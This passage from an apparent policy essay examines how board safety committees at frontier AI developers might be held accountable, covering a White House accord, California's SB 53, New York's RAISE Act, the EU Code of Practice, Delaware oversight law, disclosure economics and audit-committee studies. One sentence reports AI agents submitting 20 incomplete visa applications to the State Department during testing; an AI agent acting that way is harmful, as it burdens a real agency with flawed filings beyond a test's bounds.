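The California attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the published framework. For the smallest company covered, that is 0.2% of annual revenue. Still, the rule makes voluntary promises enforceable. A developer whose framework says a board committee must approve each release has to obtain that approval. The drawback is that a lawyer who wants to limit the company's legal liability will advise it to describe its governance as vaguely as possible.

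New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the newsletter post *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, its final text is close to SB 53's, with penalties of up to $3 million and 72 hours to report a safety incident. SB 53 normally allows 15 days to report one. The RAISE Act does not require a board committee or an outside audit either, but it creates an office to oversee the developers and publish its own annual reports. The office sits in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates New York's banks and insurers. A specialised office that deals with the same few companies every year is closer to Bovens's forum than anything in the Accord.

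Both state laws face some political risk. *Three Calls* describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. Such lawsuits may fail, but the threat could make states less eager to add duties for boards.

The European Union requires the most of boards. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives them one way to show that they comply. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the EU sets a lower threshold for the models it covers than US bills do, and includes societal risks such as large-scale manipulation.

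Commitment 8 of the Code's safety chapter requires signatories to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk: overseeing it, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the process works. Oversight counts as properly assigned if it belongs to a specific committee of the board, such as a risk or audit committee, or to a suitable independent body. The Code also calls for the people who hold these responsibilities to have enough staff, money, information and computing power. That provision could make a practical difference at OpenAI, whose committee has no staff of its own.

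The EU's system relies more on an informed regulator than on the public. Signatories to the Code send their full frameworks and model reports to the European Commission's AI Office, but publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Independent outsiders must normally evaluate the models too, with exceptions such as when a company has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act. Lacking a board committee would not by itself be an offence, since a developer may comply in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI accepted only its safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

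An older Delaware rule, not specific to AI, requires public benefit corporations to send their shareholders a statement at least every two years on how they have promoted their public benefit and the interests of people their conduct affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards the board chose for measuring progress, facts based on those standards and an assessment of the company's success. The rule covers OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both Delaware public benefit corporations, but not the other signatories.

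The board in effect sets the standards it is judged by and does the judging. The company need not publish the statement or have anyone check it, unless its certificate of incorporation or bylaws say so. Delaware sets a fairly low ownership threshold for suing over the underlying duty to balance profit against the public benefit. Shareholders in a listed company can sue if together they own 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. By comparison, investors who want to enforce Anthropic's trust agreement would need shares worth tens of billions of dollars. People who own no shares cannot bring the Delaware claim.

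| Rule | Board committee | Written description of governance | Public report | Confidential report | Outside audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accord (voluntary) | Yes | No | No | To the committee only | Yes |
| SB 53, California | No | Yes, in the published framework | Yes, with each new model | Incidents and internal-use risks, to the state | No |
| RAISE Act, New York | No | Yes, as in California | Yes, as in California | Incidents within 72 hours, to the state | No |
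| EU Code of Practice | Suggested, with alternatives | Yes, for the AI Office | Summaries, where necessary | Full framework and model reports, to the AI Office | Evaluation of models, with exceptions |
| Delaware benefit statement | No | No | To shareholders, every two years | No | Optional |

None of these rules requires a board safety committee to publish an account of its own work, whereas the SEC's 1999 rule required this of audit committees. A developer could follow every rule in the table without any outsider learning whether its directors had ever objected to a release.

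### Whether a voluntary promise is enough

The Accord's signatories say that each company is responsible for developing its technology safely, and that the four layers will give customers and the public confidence in it. Mark Zuckerberg also stressed at the White House that the public needs to trust that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". His administration worries most that regulation would make the US lose its lead over China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that people at the labs "have to accept responsibility", according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*.

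Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the task force that set the December dates. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports his view that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with harm from AI. He compared the administration's approach with aviation, where the country promoted flying and safety together, and with the SEC, which he used to chair. These are odd examples for defending voluntary commitments, because regulators must certify an aircraft before airlines can fly passengers in it, and the law requires listed companies to have audit committees.

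The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* makes a better argument for the voluntary approach. Rules written now could soon be out of date, while companies can adjust their own controls as models change. Audits might catch a flawed process before anyone gets hurt, and after an accident they could help a court decide whether a company was reckless or honestly missed the risk. The Cato Institute also sees an advantage in letting companies choose auditors who have no government licence. Because the promise is public, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, might be able to punish a company that breaks it.

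The FTC could act in a limited set of cases. If a company falsely claimed to have an independent safety committee, the deception would be fairly easy to prove. It would be much harder to prove that a committee that met twice a year had failed to "oversee" safety, because the Accord does not define the word. A published charter would give the FTC something definite to compare with the company's conduct.

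The Cato Institute also worries that the executive branch could punish companies on weak grounds, because the Accord does not specify who decides whether controls are "robust" or which sanctions are available. Without a clear standard, a regulator could sanction a company just because it had displeased the president.

Critics object most to the lack of consequences. AI Central reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren called the Accord "a recipe for disaster". It also suspects the signatories of writing rules that smaller rivals will find expensive if Congress adopts them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a policy blueprint from one of the developers, argues that liability for severe harms would attach consequences to a company's other obligations. The blueprint stated liability only as a principle and left governments to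 turn it into a workable standard. The institute also suggests that because there are only about five frontier labs, the government could run the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently than private assessors.

Bovens's definition mostly supports the critics. Under it, a ruined reputation would count as a consequence, and these companies could lose customers and, in some cases, public shareholders. But customers and shareholders can react only to what they find out, and the Accord lets each company decide what to tell them. Compulsory publication would therefore probably do more for accountability than adding a fine to the current text.

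The signatories accept in the Accord that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Clayton said the task force is considering mandatory incident reports, after Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. The task force's recommendations are due by 1 February 2027, 120 days from 4 October. The board committees' target date is the day before, so the task force will have almost no evidence of how the committees work when it advises on whether to make them compulsory.

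## Theory: how a charter and a report could change conduct, and how they could fail

A charter or a report can change what the people with the power to stop a release know, and what happens to them if they do nothing, but it cannot stop a release itself. The case for requiring safety committees to publish an account of their work depends on such effects. Lawyers, economists and sociologists have analysed several of them in detail, and some make oversight worse.

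### What the documents could change

A charter makes particular directors responsible for asking about safety. On a board of seven, each director can assume that somebody else has read the safety evaluations. If a charter gives the job to a committee of two, those two know that the others will blame them if it isn't done. The charter also entitles the committee to information, so its members can request a test result without accusing anyone. Without that entitlement, the same request might look like distrust. Finally, someone can later compare what the directors did with the duties written in the charter.

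A report can expose duties that the committee didn't carry out. If the charter calls for four meetings and the committee held two, the directors have to admit it, lie or leave the number out. Having to report may also change how directors behave during the year, because they have a reason to prepare for decisions they expect to explain. Psychologists have looked for this effect in experiments on accountability.

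Both effects depend on the report being different when the committee has done its job badly. The standard US audit committee report mostly doesn't meet this condition, because a committee that discussed the accounts for ten minutes can sign the same four statements as one that discussed them for two days.

### The duty of oversight in Delaware

Directors of Delaware companies, including OpenAI's business and Anthropic, already have a legal duty to oversee the company. William Allen, then head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, set out the modern version of that duty in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996). Employees of Caremark, a health care company, had allegedly broken federal and state laws, which led to a four-year government investigation. Shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf for failing to prevent the alleged violations.

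Allen was reviewing a proposed settlement and thought the claim was weak, since the directors appeared to have followed procedures to inform themselves. The case created a duty of oversight, but under Allen's standard directors are liable only for a sustained or systematic failure, such as never trying to set up a reasonable system for getting information to the board. The settlement he approved paid shareholders nothing. It mainly created a committee of four directors, with a list of tasks, that would meet at least four times a year to monitor compliance.

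In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted the standard and said directors can breach it either by completely failing to set up any system of reporting or controls, or by setting one up and then consciously failing to monitor it. Either way, a shareholder has to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their duty. *Delaware Supreme Court Says Plaintiff Pled Viable Caremark Claim* (2019), a post on the DealLawyers.com blog, calls such claims "notoriously difficult to establish".

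One of the few claims to survive was against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker. Listeria in its products killed three people in 2015. The company recalled everything it had made, closed its plants for months and needed a rescue financing that diluted its shareholders, according to Mondaq. Jack Marchand, a shareholder, inspected the company's books and records and then sued. According to VanHofwegen's case summary, *Marchand v. Barnhill*, he alleged that management had received ten listeria reports in the year before the outbreak and that the board's minutes contained no mention of them.

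The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit because, in its view, Marchand had questioned how well Blue Bell's reporting system worked, not whether the company had one. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed the dismissal in June 2019. According to JD Supra, the court found that the directors had no committee for food safety, no regular process for management to inform them about it and no schedule for discussing it. Blue Bell argued that government inspectors already visited its plants. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes the court's reply that complying with regulations "does not imply that the board implemented a system to monitor food safety".

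The court was only deciding whether the case could go forward, so it assumed that Marchand's allegations were true and did not find any director liable. The ruling still gave directors a strong reason to be attentive. *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill* (Atkins and Lockwood, 2019) notes that the claim was for breach of the duty of loyalty. Delaware lets companies exempt directors from damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty.

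A charter can help either side in such a case. It helps directors because a single page can nominally supply everything Blue Bell lacked. It helps a shareholder if the directors ignore it. Suppose a charter requires the committee to review every evaluation in which a model crosses a danger threshold, and the minutes show that it reviewed none of the five such evaluations. The directors could hardly say they were unaware of the duty, because they had approved the charter. A shareholder would still have to prove that the directors knew about the evaluations.

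Once a board has an oversight system, the law requires very little of it. The appeal did not disturb the lower court's distinction between having a system and having a good one, because Blue Bell lost for having none. Jones Day therefore thought the decision was no "sea change". A committee that meets every quarter, hears from management and keeps minutes has probably met the first part of the duty, even if it never asks a hard question. After that, it risks liability mainly if it knowingly ignores warning signs, the kind of failure shareholders later alleged against Boeing's directors.

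The duty has two other limits that matter for AI. It is strongest when a company breaks the law, and Delaware judges have been reluctant to apply it to business risks that turn out badly but involve nothing illegal. California's SB 53 may narrow that gap, since it makes a large developer's failure to follow its own safety framework a violation. Shareholders also sue over breaches of the duty on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company. Relatives of the people killed by the ice cream would have gained nothing from Marchand's case unless they owned Blue Bell stock.

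### When silence gives a company away

Under some conditions, a company will publish bad news even if no law or lawsuit forces it to. The argument goes back to two economics papers from 1981, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*. Milgrom imagines a salesman who can report or conceal each of several facts about his product but cannot misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration. Reporting costs nothing, and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something. The buyer then assumes that any missing fact is very bad, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

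To illustrate this "unravelling", suppose that 100 AI developers have each had an outside safety review, and that 20 received each of the scores 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. A company can publish its score or withhold it, but cannot fake it. Customers treat each silent company as if it had the average score of all the silent companies.

1. If every company stays silent, customers assume a score of 50. Companies with 75 or 100 gain by publishing, so they publish.
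2. The remaining silent companies have an average of 25, so those with 50 now gain by publishing.
3. The average falls to 12.5, and the companies with 25 publish too.
4. Only the companies with 0 are left, and customers correctly assume the worst about them.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers still keep so much to themselves. In his model, outsiders don't know whether the manager has any information to disclose. Suppose half of the 100 companies never had a review, customers can't tell which ones, and those companies are as safe, on average, as the others. Ten of the reviewed companies now have each score. The 50 companies without a review would have averaged 50, so silence no longer implies a bad score. If the companies that scored 0 and 25 also stay silent, the average for all 70 silent companies is (50 × 50 + 10 × 25 + 10 × 0) ÷ 70, or about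 39. A company that scored 25 is therefore better off saying nothing, and the process stops there.

| Score | Every company had a review | One in ten had none | Half had none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50, 75 or 100 | Publishes | Publishes | Publishes |
| 25 | Publishes | Publishes | Withholds |
| 0 | Gains nothing by withholding | Withholds | Withholds |
| What customers infer from silence | 0 | About 18 | About 39 |

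The middle column suggests that a charter could make a report more informative. If the charter requires an outside review of every major model, and outsiders believe that the company obeys its charter, they know that a result exists and can take silence as a sign that it was unfavorable. If the charter only requires the committee to "consider" reviews from time to time, silence could also mean that no review took place.

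Unravelling also requires statements that outsiders can verify and readers who react to silence. The salesman in Milgrom's model may give a vague answer as long as it is true, but sceptical buyers assume the worst that is consistent with it. By that logic, readers should treat a committee's statement that it "reviewed safety matters" as almost no better than silence, but they rarely seem to. Lawsuits are another obstacle because they make disclosure costly, and fear of them shaped the SEC's 1999 rule.

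If the theory applied to safety committees, a detailed report from one leading developer would lead its rivals to publish their own, and companies that published nothing would lose customers or pay more for insurance. The evidence so far suggests that it doesn't apply, since investors were willing to buy Anthropic's shares although its prospectus reportedly promised no committee report. Perhaps they thought there was little to report. They may also not care, since an investor can lose no more than the price of the shares, even in a catastrophe that does far more harm to other people.

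### Managers who tell a strict board less

A committee can only report what it knows, and it learns most of that from the managers it oversees. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) models a board whose directors both advise and monitor the chief executive. Information makes the board better at both. The chief executive likes advice, which makes the company more valuable, but dislikes monitoring, because directors who monitor successfully take decisions away from him.

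In the model, shareholders first choose how independent the board will be. The chief executive then learns something about a major project and, if the board hasn't learned it too, decides whether to tell the directors. The board does its own research and chooses how hard to monitor. Its monitoring may succeed, in which case it picks the project; otherwise the chief executive picks, with the board's advice. More independent boards monitor harder, so the chief executive risks more by telling them the truth. Past a certain degree of independence, the chief executive stops telling them, and shareholders may do better with a friendlier board.

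Adams and Ferreira's result assumes that directors cannot force the chief executive to share information. They defend this assumption on the grounds that directors who spend little time at the company may not know what to ask for, which makes it difficult to punish him for withholding information. A charter can make the assumption less true by listing what managers must hand over, such as all test results above a threshold and every security incident. It cannot do much to help directors learn of a worry that an engineer has mentioned to the chief executive but nobody has written down.

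OpenAI's committee can halt a release, so in this model executives have good reason to be guarded with it. Adams and Ferreira find that it can help to split the two roles, as in countries where a supervisory board monitors and a separate management board advises. A chief executive can then be frank with the advisers without giving the monitors information they could act on. OpenAI has a partial split, because its safety committee belongs to the nonprofit. But the committee's chair also receives the papers that go to the business's directors, so executives who want candid advice from those directors have to inform the person most likely to stop them. This is probably still better than leaving the chair uninformed, but it gives executives a reason to be guarded with the directors too.

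One could test the theory by comparing what directors received before and after their committee gained a veto. Less detailed briefings after the change would support it, as would serious problems that reached the committee from whistleblowers or outside auditors before managers mentioned them. Blue Bell doesn't fit the theory neatly, because its directors allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety, yet the listeria reports still didn't reach them. Managers may be more candid with a friendly board, but apparently they also need someone to ask them for information.

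### Publishing decisions or results

Even if the committee does get the facts, publishing its decisions could make those decisions worse, according to Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*. In his model, an expert makes a decision on someone else's behalf and cares only about seeming able, but nobody, including the expert, knows how able the expert is. Prat finds that letting outsiders see the consequence of the decision helps them, while letting them see the decision itself can backfire.

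To apply his abstract main example to safety committees, suppose that half of all new models are dangerous and half of all committees are able. An able committee always recognises a dangerous model, but its judgement of a safe model is no better than chance. A weak committee's judgement is no better than chance for either kind of model.

If outsiders learn only whether the decision turned out to be right, a committee does best by following its reading. Able committees are then right about every dangerous model and weak committees about half of them, for an average of 3/4. Both kinds of committee are right about half of the safe models. Overall, committees make the right decision 5/8 of the time.

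Now let outsiders see the decision too. If they expect committees to follow their readings, they will think as follows:

| | Model was dangerous | Model was safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Committee halted it | 2/3 chance that the committee is able | 1/2 |
| Committee released it | 0 | 1/2 |

Halting a model never looks worse to outsiders than releasing it, and sometimes looks better. Even a committee that reads a model as "safe" therefore has a reason to halt it, so outsiders can no longer expect committees to follow their readings. The remaining outcome is that every committee makes the same decision whatever it finds. Each committee is right only half the time, and outsiders learn nothing about its ability.

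A committee that wants to look clever might halt every release, though that may seem a minor risk at an AI developer. The same motive will lead it to approve releases despite its doubts if outsiders mainly admire committees for recognising which models are safe.

The damage depends on one decision looking much smarter than the other. If able committees in the example raised false alarms about at most 25% of safe models, instead of 50%, they could act on their readings even when their decisions were public, and publication would only help outsiders judge them. The damage also depends on how often outsiders see the consequences. Prat shows that when consequences are harder to observe, less publicity about decisions is enough to make experts conform, because only the fear of visible failure keeps them honest. Halting a model is an extreme case, since nobody finds out what it would have done.

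Delaying disclosure offers a way to avoid this problem. Sweden has one of the strongest freedom of information laws, but Prat notes that its citizens have no right to information about a public decision until the government carries it out. An annual committee report has a similar delay. A report in March on the previous year's releases would let readers see some of the consequences along with the decisions, which is better for this purpose than publishing each vote on the day it is taken.

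The theory would gain support if committees dissented less and decided more predictably once their votes became public. Prat points to a study in which US pension funds did worse than mutual funds, even though professionals watched the pension funds' strategies more closely. The result fits his model, but it is fairly weak evidence because the two kinds of fund differ in so many other ways.

### Ceremonial oversight

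The economic models all assume that somebody is trying to learn from the documents. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan doubted this in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). They argued that many organisations adopt formal structures because society expects a respectable organisation to have them, whether or not the structures help with the work. Adopting them gives an organisation legitimacy, which brings money and protection from criticism.

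Formal structures often get in the way of the work, so managers separate the two. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. In a decoupled company, the committee meets and keeps its minutes in order, but the decisions are made elsewhere. This can continue without anyone lying, because people assume that others are acting in good faith and avoid inspections that might prove otherwise.

Michael Power, a British accounting professor, described how auditing can add to the problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors often cannot check what people care about, such as whether a hospital treats its patients well, so they check whether the hospital has a system for monitoring its own quality. Managers respond by producing records that auditors can check. After a scandal, governments tend to ask for more auditing and seldom ask whether the earlier audits checked the right things. The White House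 Accord's audits of internal controls are open to the same criticism.

The argument is strongest where outsiders find results hard to measure and reward appearances instead, as seems to be the case in AI safety at the moment. A developer can easily show outsiders its committee charter, but even its own researchers may disagree about how dangerous its newest model is.

If oversight were ceremonial, companies would adopt committees when politicians or investors expected them, not when their models became more dangerous. Their charters would look alike even though their businesses differed, and their reports would give the number of meetings and policies. Above all, managers would act as they had before. If a committee delayed a profitable release, or got managers to fund a safeguard they had previously refused, that would be evidence against the theory that oversight is ceremonial.

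A committee that approves every release may be doing so without scrutiny, or managers may be fixing problems in advance because they expect the committee to object. To tell the two apart, an investigator would need to know whether managers reran tests, added safeguards or dropped features in the weeks before each meeting because the committee was about to look. Neither a charter nor the usual kind of committee report contains that information.

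## What studies of company records find about audit committee charters and reports

Academics can rarely observe a board committee at work, so most research on audit committees relies on what companies publish. Proxy statements and annual reports show fairly reliably whether companies comply with the disclosure rules and how much their charters and reports differ. Researchers find it much harder to tell from these documents whether a better charter or a fuller report leads to better accounts. This last question matters most for safety committees, because publishing a charter or report without changing anything else would be a clear case of ceremonial oversight.

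### Duties in the charter and duties in the report

*Disclosures in Audit Committee Charters and Reports* (Carcello, Hermanson and Neal, 2002) examined a random sample of 150 proxy statements that US companies filed in spring 2001, soon after the SEC's rules took effect. Companies mostly made the required disclosures. For example, committees generally confirmed that they had reviewed and discussed the financial statements with management. But the activities that committees reported differed from the duties in their charters. The researchers thought disclosure was poor enough to justify further reform in three areas: the number of meetings, oversight of interim accounts and oversight of internal audit.

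The mismatch is hard to interpret. Some committees may have skipped duties that their charters gave them, while others may have done the work and not mentioned it, since the SEC only asked for a few standard statements. Carcello, Hermanson and Neal also found that committees volunteered more information at banks, larger companies and companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange, and when the committees were more independent. They accept that these committees may have been more active, or may just have been keener on disclosure.

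An audit committee would remove much of this ambiguity by reporting whether it had carried out each duty in its charter, but US rules have never required this.

The gap between what audit committees do and what they disclose has persisted. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents US audit firms, has tracked audit committee disclosures since 2014 with the data firm Audit Analytics. Its sample is the S&P 1500, which combines the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, with two indexes of smaller ones. The headline of its twelfth edition, *Annual Audit Committee Disclosure Barometer Reveals Stagnation in Key Disclosure Areas* (2025), is a fair summary of the trend. Sibayan (2025) reports in *Report Shows the Stagnation and Decline of Audit Committee Disclosures* that only 38% of S&P 500 companies disclosed an annual evaluation of the external auditor, down from 39% the year before.

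All of these companies' audit committees are legally responsible for overseeing the auditor, so most of the 62% that don't mention evaluating it probably do evaluate it. The figure has barely changed in a year, so companies apparently suffer very little for leaving this out, contrary to what Milgrom's theory of disclosure would predict.

Companies have been better at disclosing information about the directors themselves. According to the Center for Audit Quality, companies continue to publish skills matrices (tables of each director's expertise) at high rates, and more now disclose that their boards have cybersecurity expertise. These disclosures describe the directors' expertise but not what they did during the year. An AI developer could similarly fill a safety committee's report with its members' credentials.

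In a separate commentary, the Center for Audit Quality quotes advice that benchmarking helps committees ensure they are "telling their governance story as effectively as they’re doing the work". This assumes that the committees' work is good and only their reporting is weak. The figures are consistent with that assumption but can't confirm it.

Audit committee charters and reports vary most on duties that the law doesn't specify. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Making Audit Committee Disclosure More Transparent Requires Investor Feedback* (2023), many audit committees now oversee cybersecurity, environmental and social reporting, and the company's general risk management. Neither Sarbanes-Oxley nor the SEC explicitly assigns them these duties, and boards divide them up differently, so outsiders depend on the charter and the proxy statement to learn who is responsible for what. Responsibility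 for safety at an AI developer is similarly unspecified. A charter would therefore tell outsiders more about safety than it does about financial reporting, where the law already sets most of the duties.

### Clear mandates and earnings management

To test whether charters improve accounts, researchers need a measure of how good the accounts are. Many use "abnormal accruals" rather than restatements (corrections to accounts a company has already published), because restatements are fairly rare and can take years to appear.

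A company's profit differs from its cash flow because accountants record some income before customers pay, and some costs before or after the company pays them. These adjustments are called accruals. Most are legitimate, but a manager can abuse them to report a higher profit, for instance by underestimating how many customers will fail to pay. Researchers estimate what a company's accruals would normally be, given things like its sales growth and equipment, and call the rest abnormal. Large abnormal accruals are at most a warning sign, because an honest company can also have them in an unusual year.

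Bédard, Chtourou and Courteau (2004) used this measure to compare two groups of US companies, one with relatively high abnormal accruals in 1996 and one with relatively low ones. Aggressive earnings management was less common where the audit committee had a clear mandate defining its responsibilities. It was also less common where the members had financial and governance expertise, and where they were more independent. The pattern was similar whether managers had pushed profits up or down. (Managers sometimes understate profits in a good year so that they have something in reserve for a bad one.)

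In 1996 no rule yet required listed companies to have a charter, so the researchers could compare companies that had chosen to write a clear mandate with those that hadn't. But the fact that companies chose is also the main weakness of the result. A chief financial officer who intends to manipulate profits has reason to resist a clear mandate, unlike one who intends to keep honest books. Companies with clear mandates could therefore have had better accounts even if nobody consulted the mandate after it was written.

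The effects of independence, expertise and a written mandate are also hard to separate, because a board that takes oversight seriously will tend to appoint independent experts and write down their duties. Statistical adjustment can partly separate the effect of the mandate from that of the experts if enough companies have one without the other, but it cannot adjust for a trait nobody measured, such as how much the chief executive minded being questioned.

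Comparing companies with high and low abnormal accruals makes a difference easier to detect, but it gives little indication of how much a clear mandate would improve the accounts of an ordinary company in between.

Researchers can no longer compare listed US companies that have charters with those that don't, because the stock exchanges now require every listed company to have one. They can still compare long charters with short ones, but a company's lawyers may influence length more than its directors do. AI developers today are like listed companies before 1999, in that some have given a board committee a defined mandate and others apparently haven't. But there are too few leading developers for a similar statistical comparison.

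### The British reform of 2013

A change in the law can partly avoid this problem, because companies then adopt a new report whether or not they are well run. The best example is the British reform that took effect for financial years ending on or after 30 September 2013. It applied to companies with a premium listing on the London Stock Exchange, the listing category with the strictest governance requirements.

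Audit committees at these companies had to report on significant issues, as Tesco's later did. They also had to explain how they had assessed the external auditor, how long it had held the job and when the company had last invited other firms to bid for the work. Auditors had to describe the main risks of misstatement, the size of error they would treat as important and the scope of their audit. They also had to disclose if they thought the committee's report did not properly cover the issues they had raised with the committee, so an auditor who had taken part in the discussions could publicly contradict it.

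Reid, Carcello and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of Auditor and Audit Committee Report Changes on Audit Quality*, compared each company's first year under the new rules with the year before. Across 227 companies, the average size of abnormal accruals fell from 7.8% of assets to 5.9%. The fall was still 1.9 percentage points, more than a quarter of the two-year average of 6.8%, after they adjusted for factors such as company size, profitability and debt.

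The other measure was how often companies beat analysts' profit forecasts by no more than one cent per share. Some companies will do so by luck, but a large number of such narrow successes suggests that managers are nudging the figures. Among 344 companies, the share that narrowly beat forecasts fell from 34% to about 26%, or by 7.4 percentage points after adjustments.

Accounts might have improved in 2013 for reasons other than the reform, so Reid and colleagues also looked at two groups of companies that the reform did not cover. One was listed on the Alternative Investment Market (AIM), the London exchange's market for smaller, growing companies, and the other was American. The researchers subtracted each group's change from the change at the companies under the new rules.

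| Comparison group | Change at companies under the new rules | Change in the comparison group | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIM companies | −1.9 | +1.0 | −2.9 |
| US companies | −2.2 | +22.6 | −24.8 |

*Abnormal accruals, in percentage points of assets, worked out from the published regression coefficients.*

The comparison with AIM companies supports the claim that the reform helped, although AIM companies are smaller and differ in other ways. The comparison with US companies is much less convincing than the size of the difference suggests, because nearly all of the difference comes from an apparent rise of 22.6 percentage points among them. It is hard to believe that typical American accounts got that much worse in a year, and a few companies with extreme figures seem a more likely explanation.

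Reid and colleagues also checked whether the improvement was part of an existing trend. Abnormal accruals fell by 2.6 percentage points more in the reform year than in the year before, which counts against a steady trend. But if accruals fell by about 1.9 points in the reform year, they must have risen by roughly 0.7 points the year before, so some of the fall may have been a return to normal. The equivalent check on profit forecasts gave a weak result. It met the loosest usual standard of significance only because the researchers used a one-sided test, which counts only movement in the expected direction.

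Audit fees rose by 3.4%, no more than in the previous year, and auditors took about 61 days to finish both before and after the reform. Reid and colleagues suggest that accounts may have improved without much extra auditing because the new reports gave auditors and committees more leverage over managers. A committee that may have to describe a disputed estimate in public can push managers harder to choose a cautious one.

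This would be encouraging for safety committees, because it would mean that the prospect of publication helps directors in private negotiations. But nobody observed those negotiations, and the argument rests on the auditor's fees and delays. The study did not measure how much work the committees themselves did.

### Why a second team found no improvement

Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of adopting an expanded auditor's report in the United Kingdom*, studied the same reform and found no evidence that it changed audit quality, audit fees or investors' reactions. Like the other team, they compared premium-listed companies with AIM companies and used abnormal accruals, so the two teams should have reached similar answers.

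| | Reid and colleagues | Gutierrez and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period | One year before and one after, plus an earlier year for one check | Two years before and two after |
| Comparison | AIM and US companies | AIM companies |
| Main measures of quality | Abnormal accruals; narrowly beating forecasts | Abnormal accruals |
| Finding on quality | Abnormal accruals fell by 1.9% of assets | No evidence of a change |
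| Finding on audit fees | Up 3.4%, perhaps because of an existing trend | No evidence of a change |

The number of years compared could make a large difference. Suppose that average abnormal accruals over four years were 6.0%, 7.8%, 5.9% and 6.2% of assets. The middle two figures come from Reid and colleagues, and the other two are invented. Comparing only the middle years gives a fall of 1.9 percentage points. Comparing the average of the first two years with the average of the last two gives a fall of 0.85 points, which is much easier to mistake for chance.

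Something like this may have happened. Minutti-Meza's review *The art of conversation* (2021) describes his team's attempt to reconcile the two sets of results. They found that the fall in abnormal accruals depended on the formula used and the years included. They also failed to reproduce the result on profit forecasts, or a later one from Reid's team on how strongly share prices respond to reported profits. Minutti-Meza co-wrote the paper that found no effect, so he is not a neutral judge, but a real and sizeable improvement should not depend so heavily on the choice of formula.

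The failure to find a change does not show that there was none, because abnormal accruals are a noisy measure that could easily hide a modest improvement. IFAC's *Consequences of Changing the UK Auditor's Report*, a summary of an earlier draft of the paper, adds that two years of new reports may be too few to reveal long-term effects. Reid and colleagues could not use two better measures. It was too early for restatements to appear, and there were too few formal reservations by auditors about a company's accounts, with only six in the year before the reform and three in the year after.

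### Whether the committee's report made any difference

Even if Reid and colleagues are right that accounts improved, the committee reports may not be the cause. Auditors and committees changed their reports in the same year and at the same companies, so comparing those companies with others can't separate the effects of the two changes. Around the same time, companies in the FTSE 350, an index of larger British companies, also had to start putting their audits out to tender at least every ten years or explain why not. Auditors who expect to compete for their jobs might behave differently whatever the reports contain.

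The 2015 draft of the study had both the auditor's report and the audit committee's report in its title. The version later published in a journal, *Impact of Auditor Report Changes on Financial Reporting Quality and Audit Costs* (2019), mentions only the auditor's report in its title and attributes the improvement to the new auditor's reports. Citing it as proof that committee reports work goes well beyond its conclusions.

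In principle, researchers could assess the committee's contribution by studying places where only the auditor's report changed. AIM companies adopted the new auditor's report in 2017, but the Corporate Governance Code did not bind their committees. Minutti-Meza reports that his team found no evidence that this second wave of adoption affected audit quality. The introduction of critical audit matters in the US in 2019 also changed only the auditor's report. Minutti-Meza also reviews work by Burke and colleagues, who found no overall change in audit quality there, although companies revised the notes to their accounts that the auditors had referred to.

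Results from elsewhere are less consistent. In New Zealand, *Assessing the impact of the new auditor's report* (2019) found that abnormal accruals fell after auditors adopted the new format, but the study had a very small sample and no comparison group. The reform took effect a year apart in Hong Kong and mainland China, so Liao and colleagues could compare the two markets. They found no effect on audit quality. Zeng and colleagues found an improvement in mainland China, but their comparison group had only about 90 companies.

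The better-designed studies of the auditor's report alone mostly found no effect. If Britain did see an improvement, their results would be weak evidence that the committee's report, which also changed there, helped. But they fit equally well with the simpler explanation that neither report had much effect.

### What readers did with the new reports

Charters and reports are supposed to work partly through their readers, who might sell shares or lend less to a company whose report worries them. The two teams also disagree about how investors responded to the new reports. Reid and colleagues mention their companion paper, *Are Auditor and Audit Committee Report Changes Useful to Investors?*, which measured how much investors traded and concluded that the new auditor and committee reports were more useful than the old boilerplate. Gutierrez and colleagues found no evidence that investors reacted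 differently when the new reports came out.

Minutti-Meza describes a further test in which his team counted the risks that a company's auditor had disclosed but its audit committee had not included in its report. Investors did not react more strongly to companies with more of these risks, though they would be expected to if the auditor's additional disclosures had been news. In another study he reviews, Lennox and colleagues searched companies' earlier announcements by hand and found that the vast majority of the risks had already appeared there.

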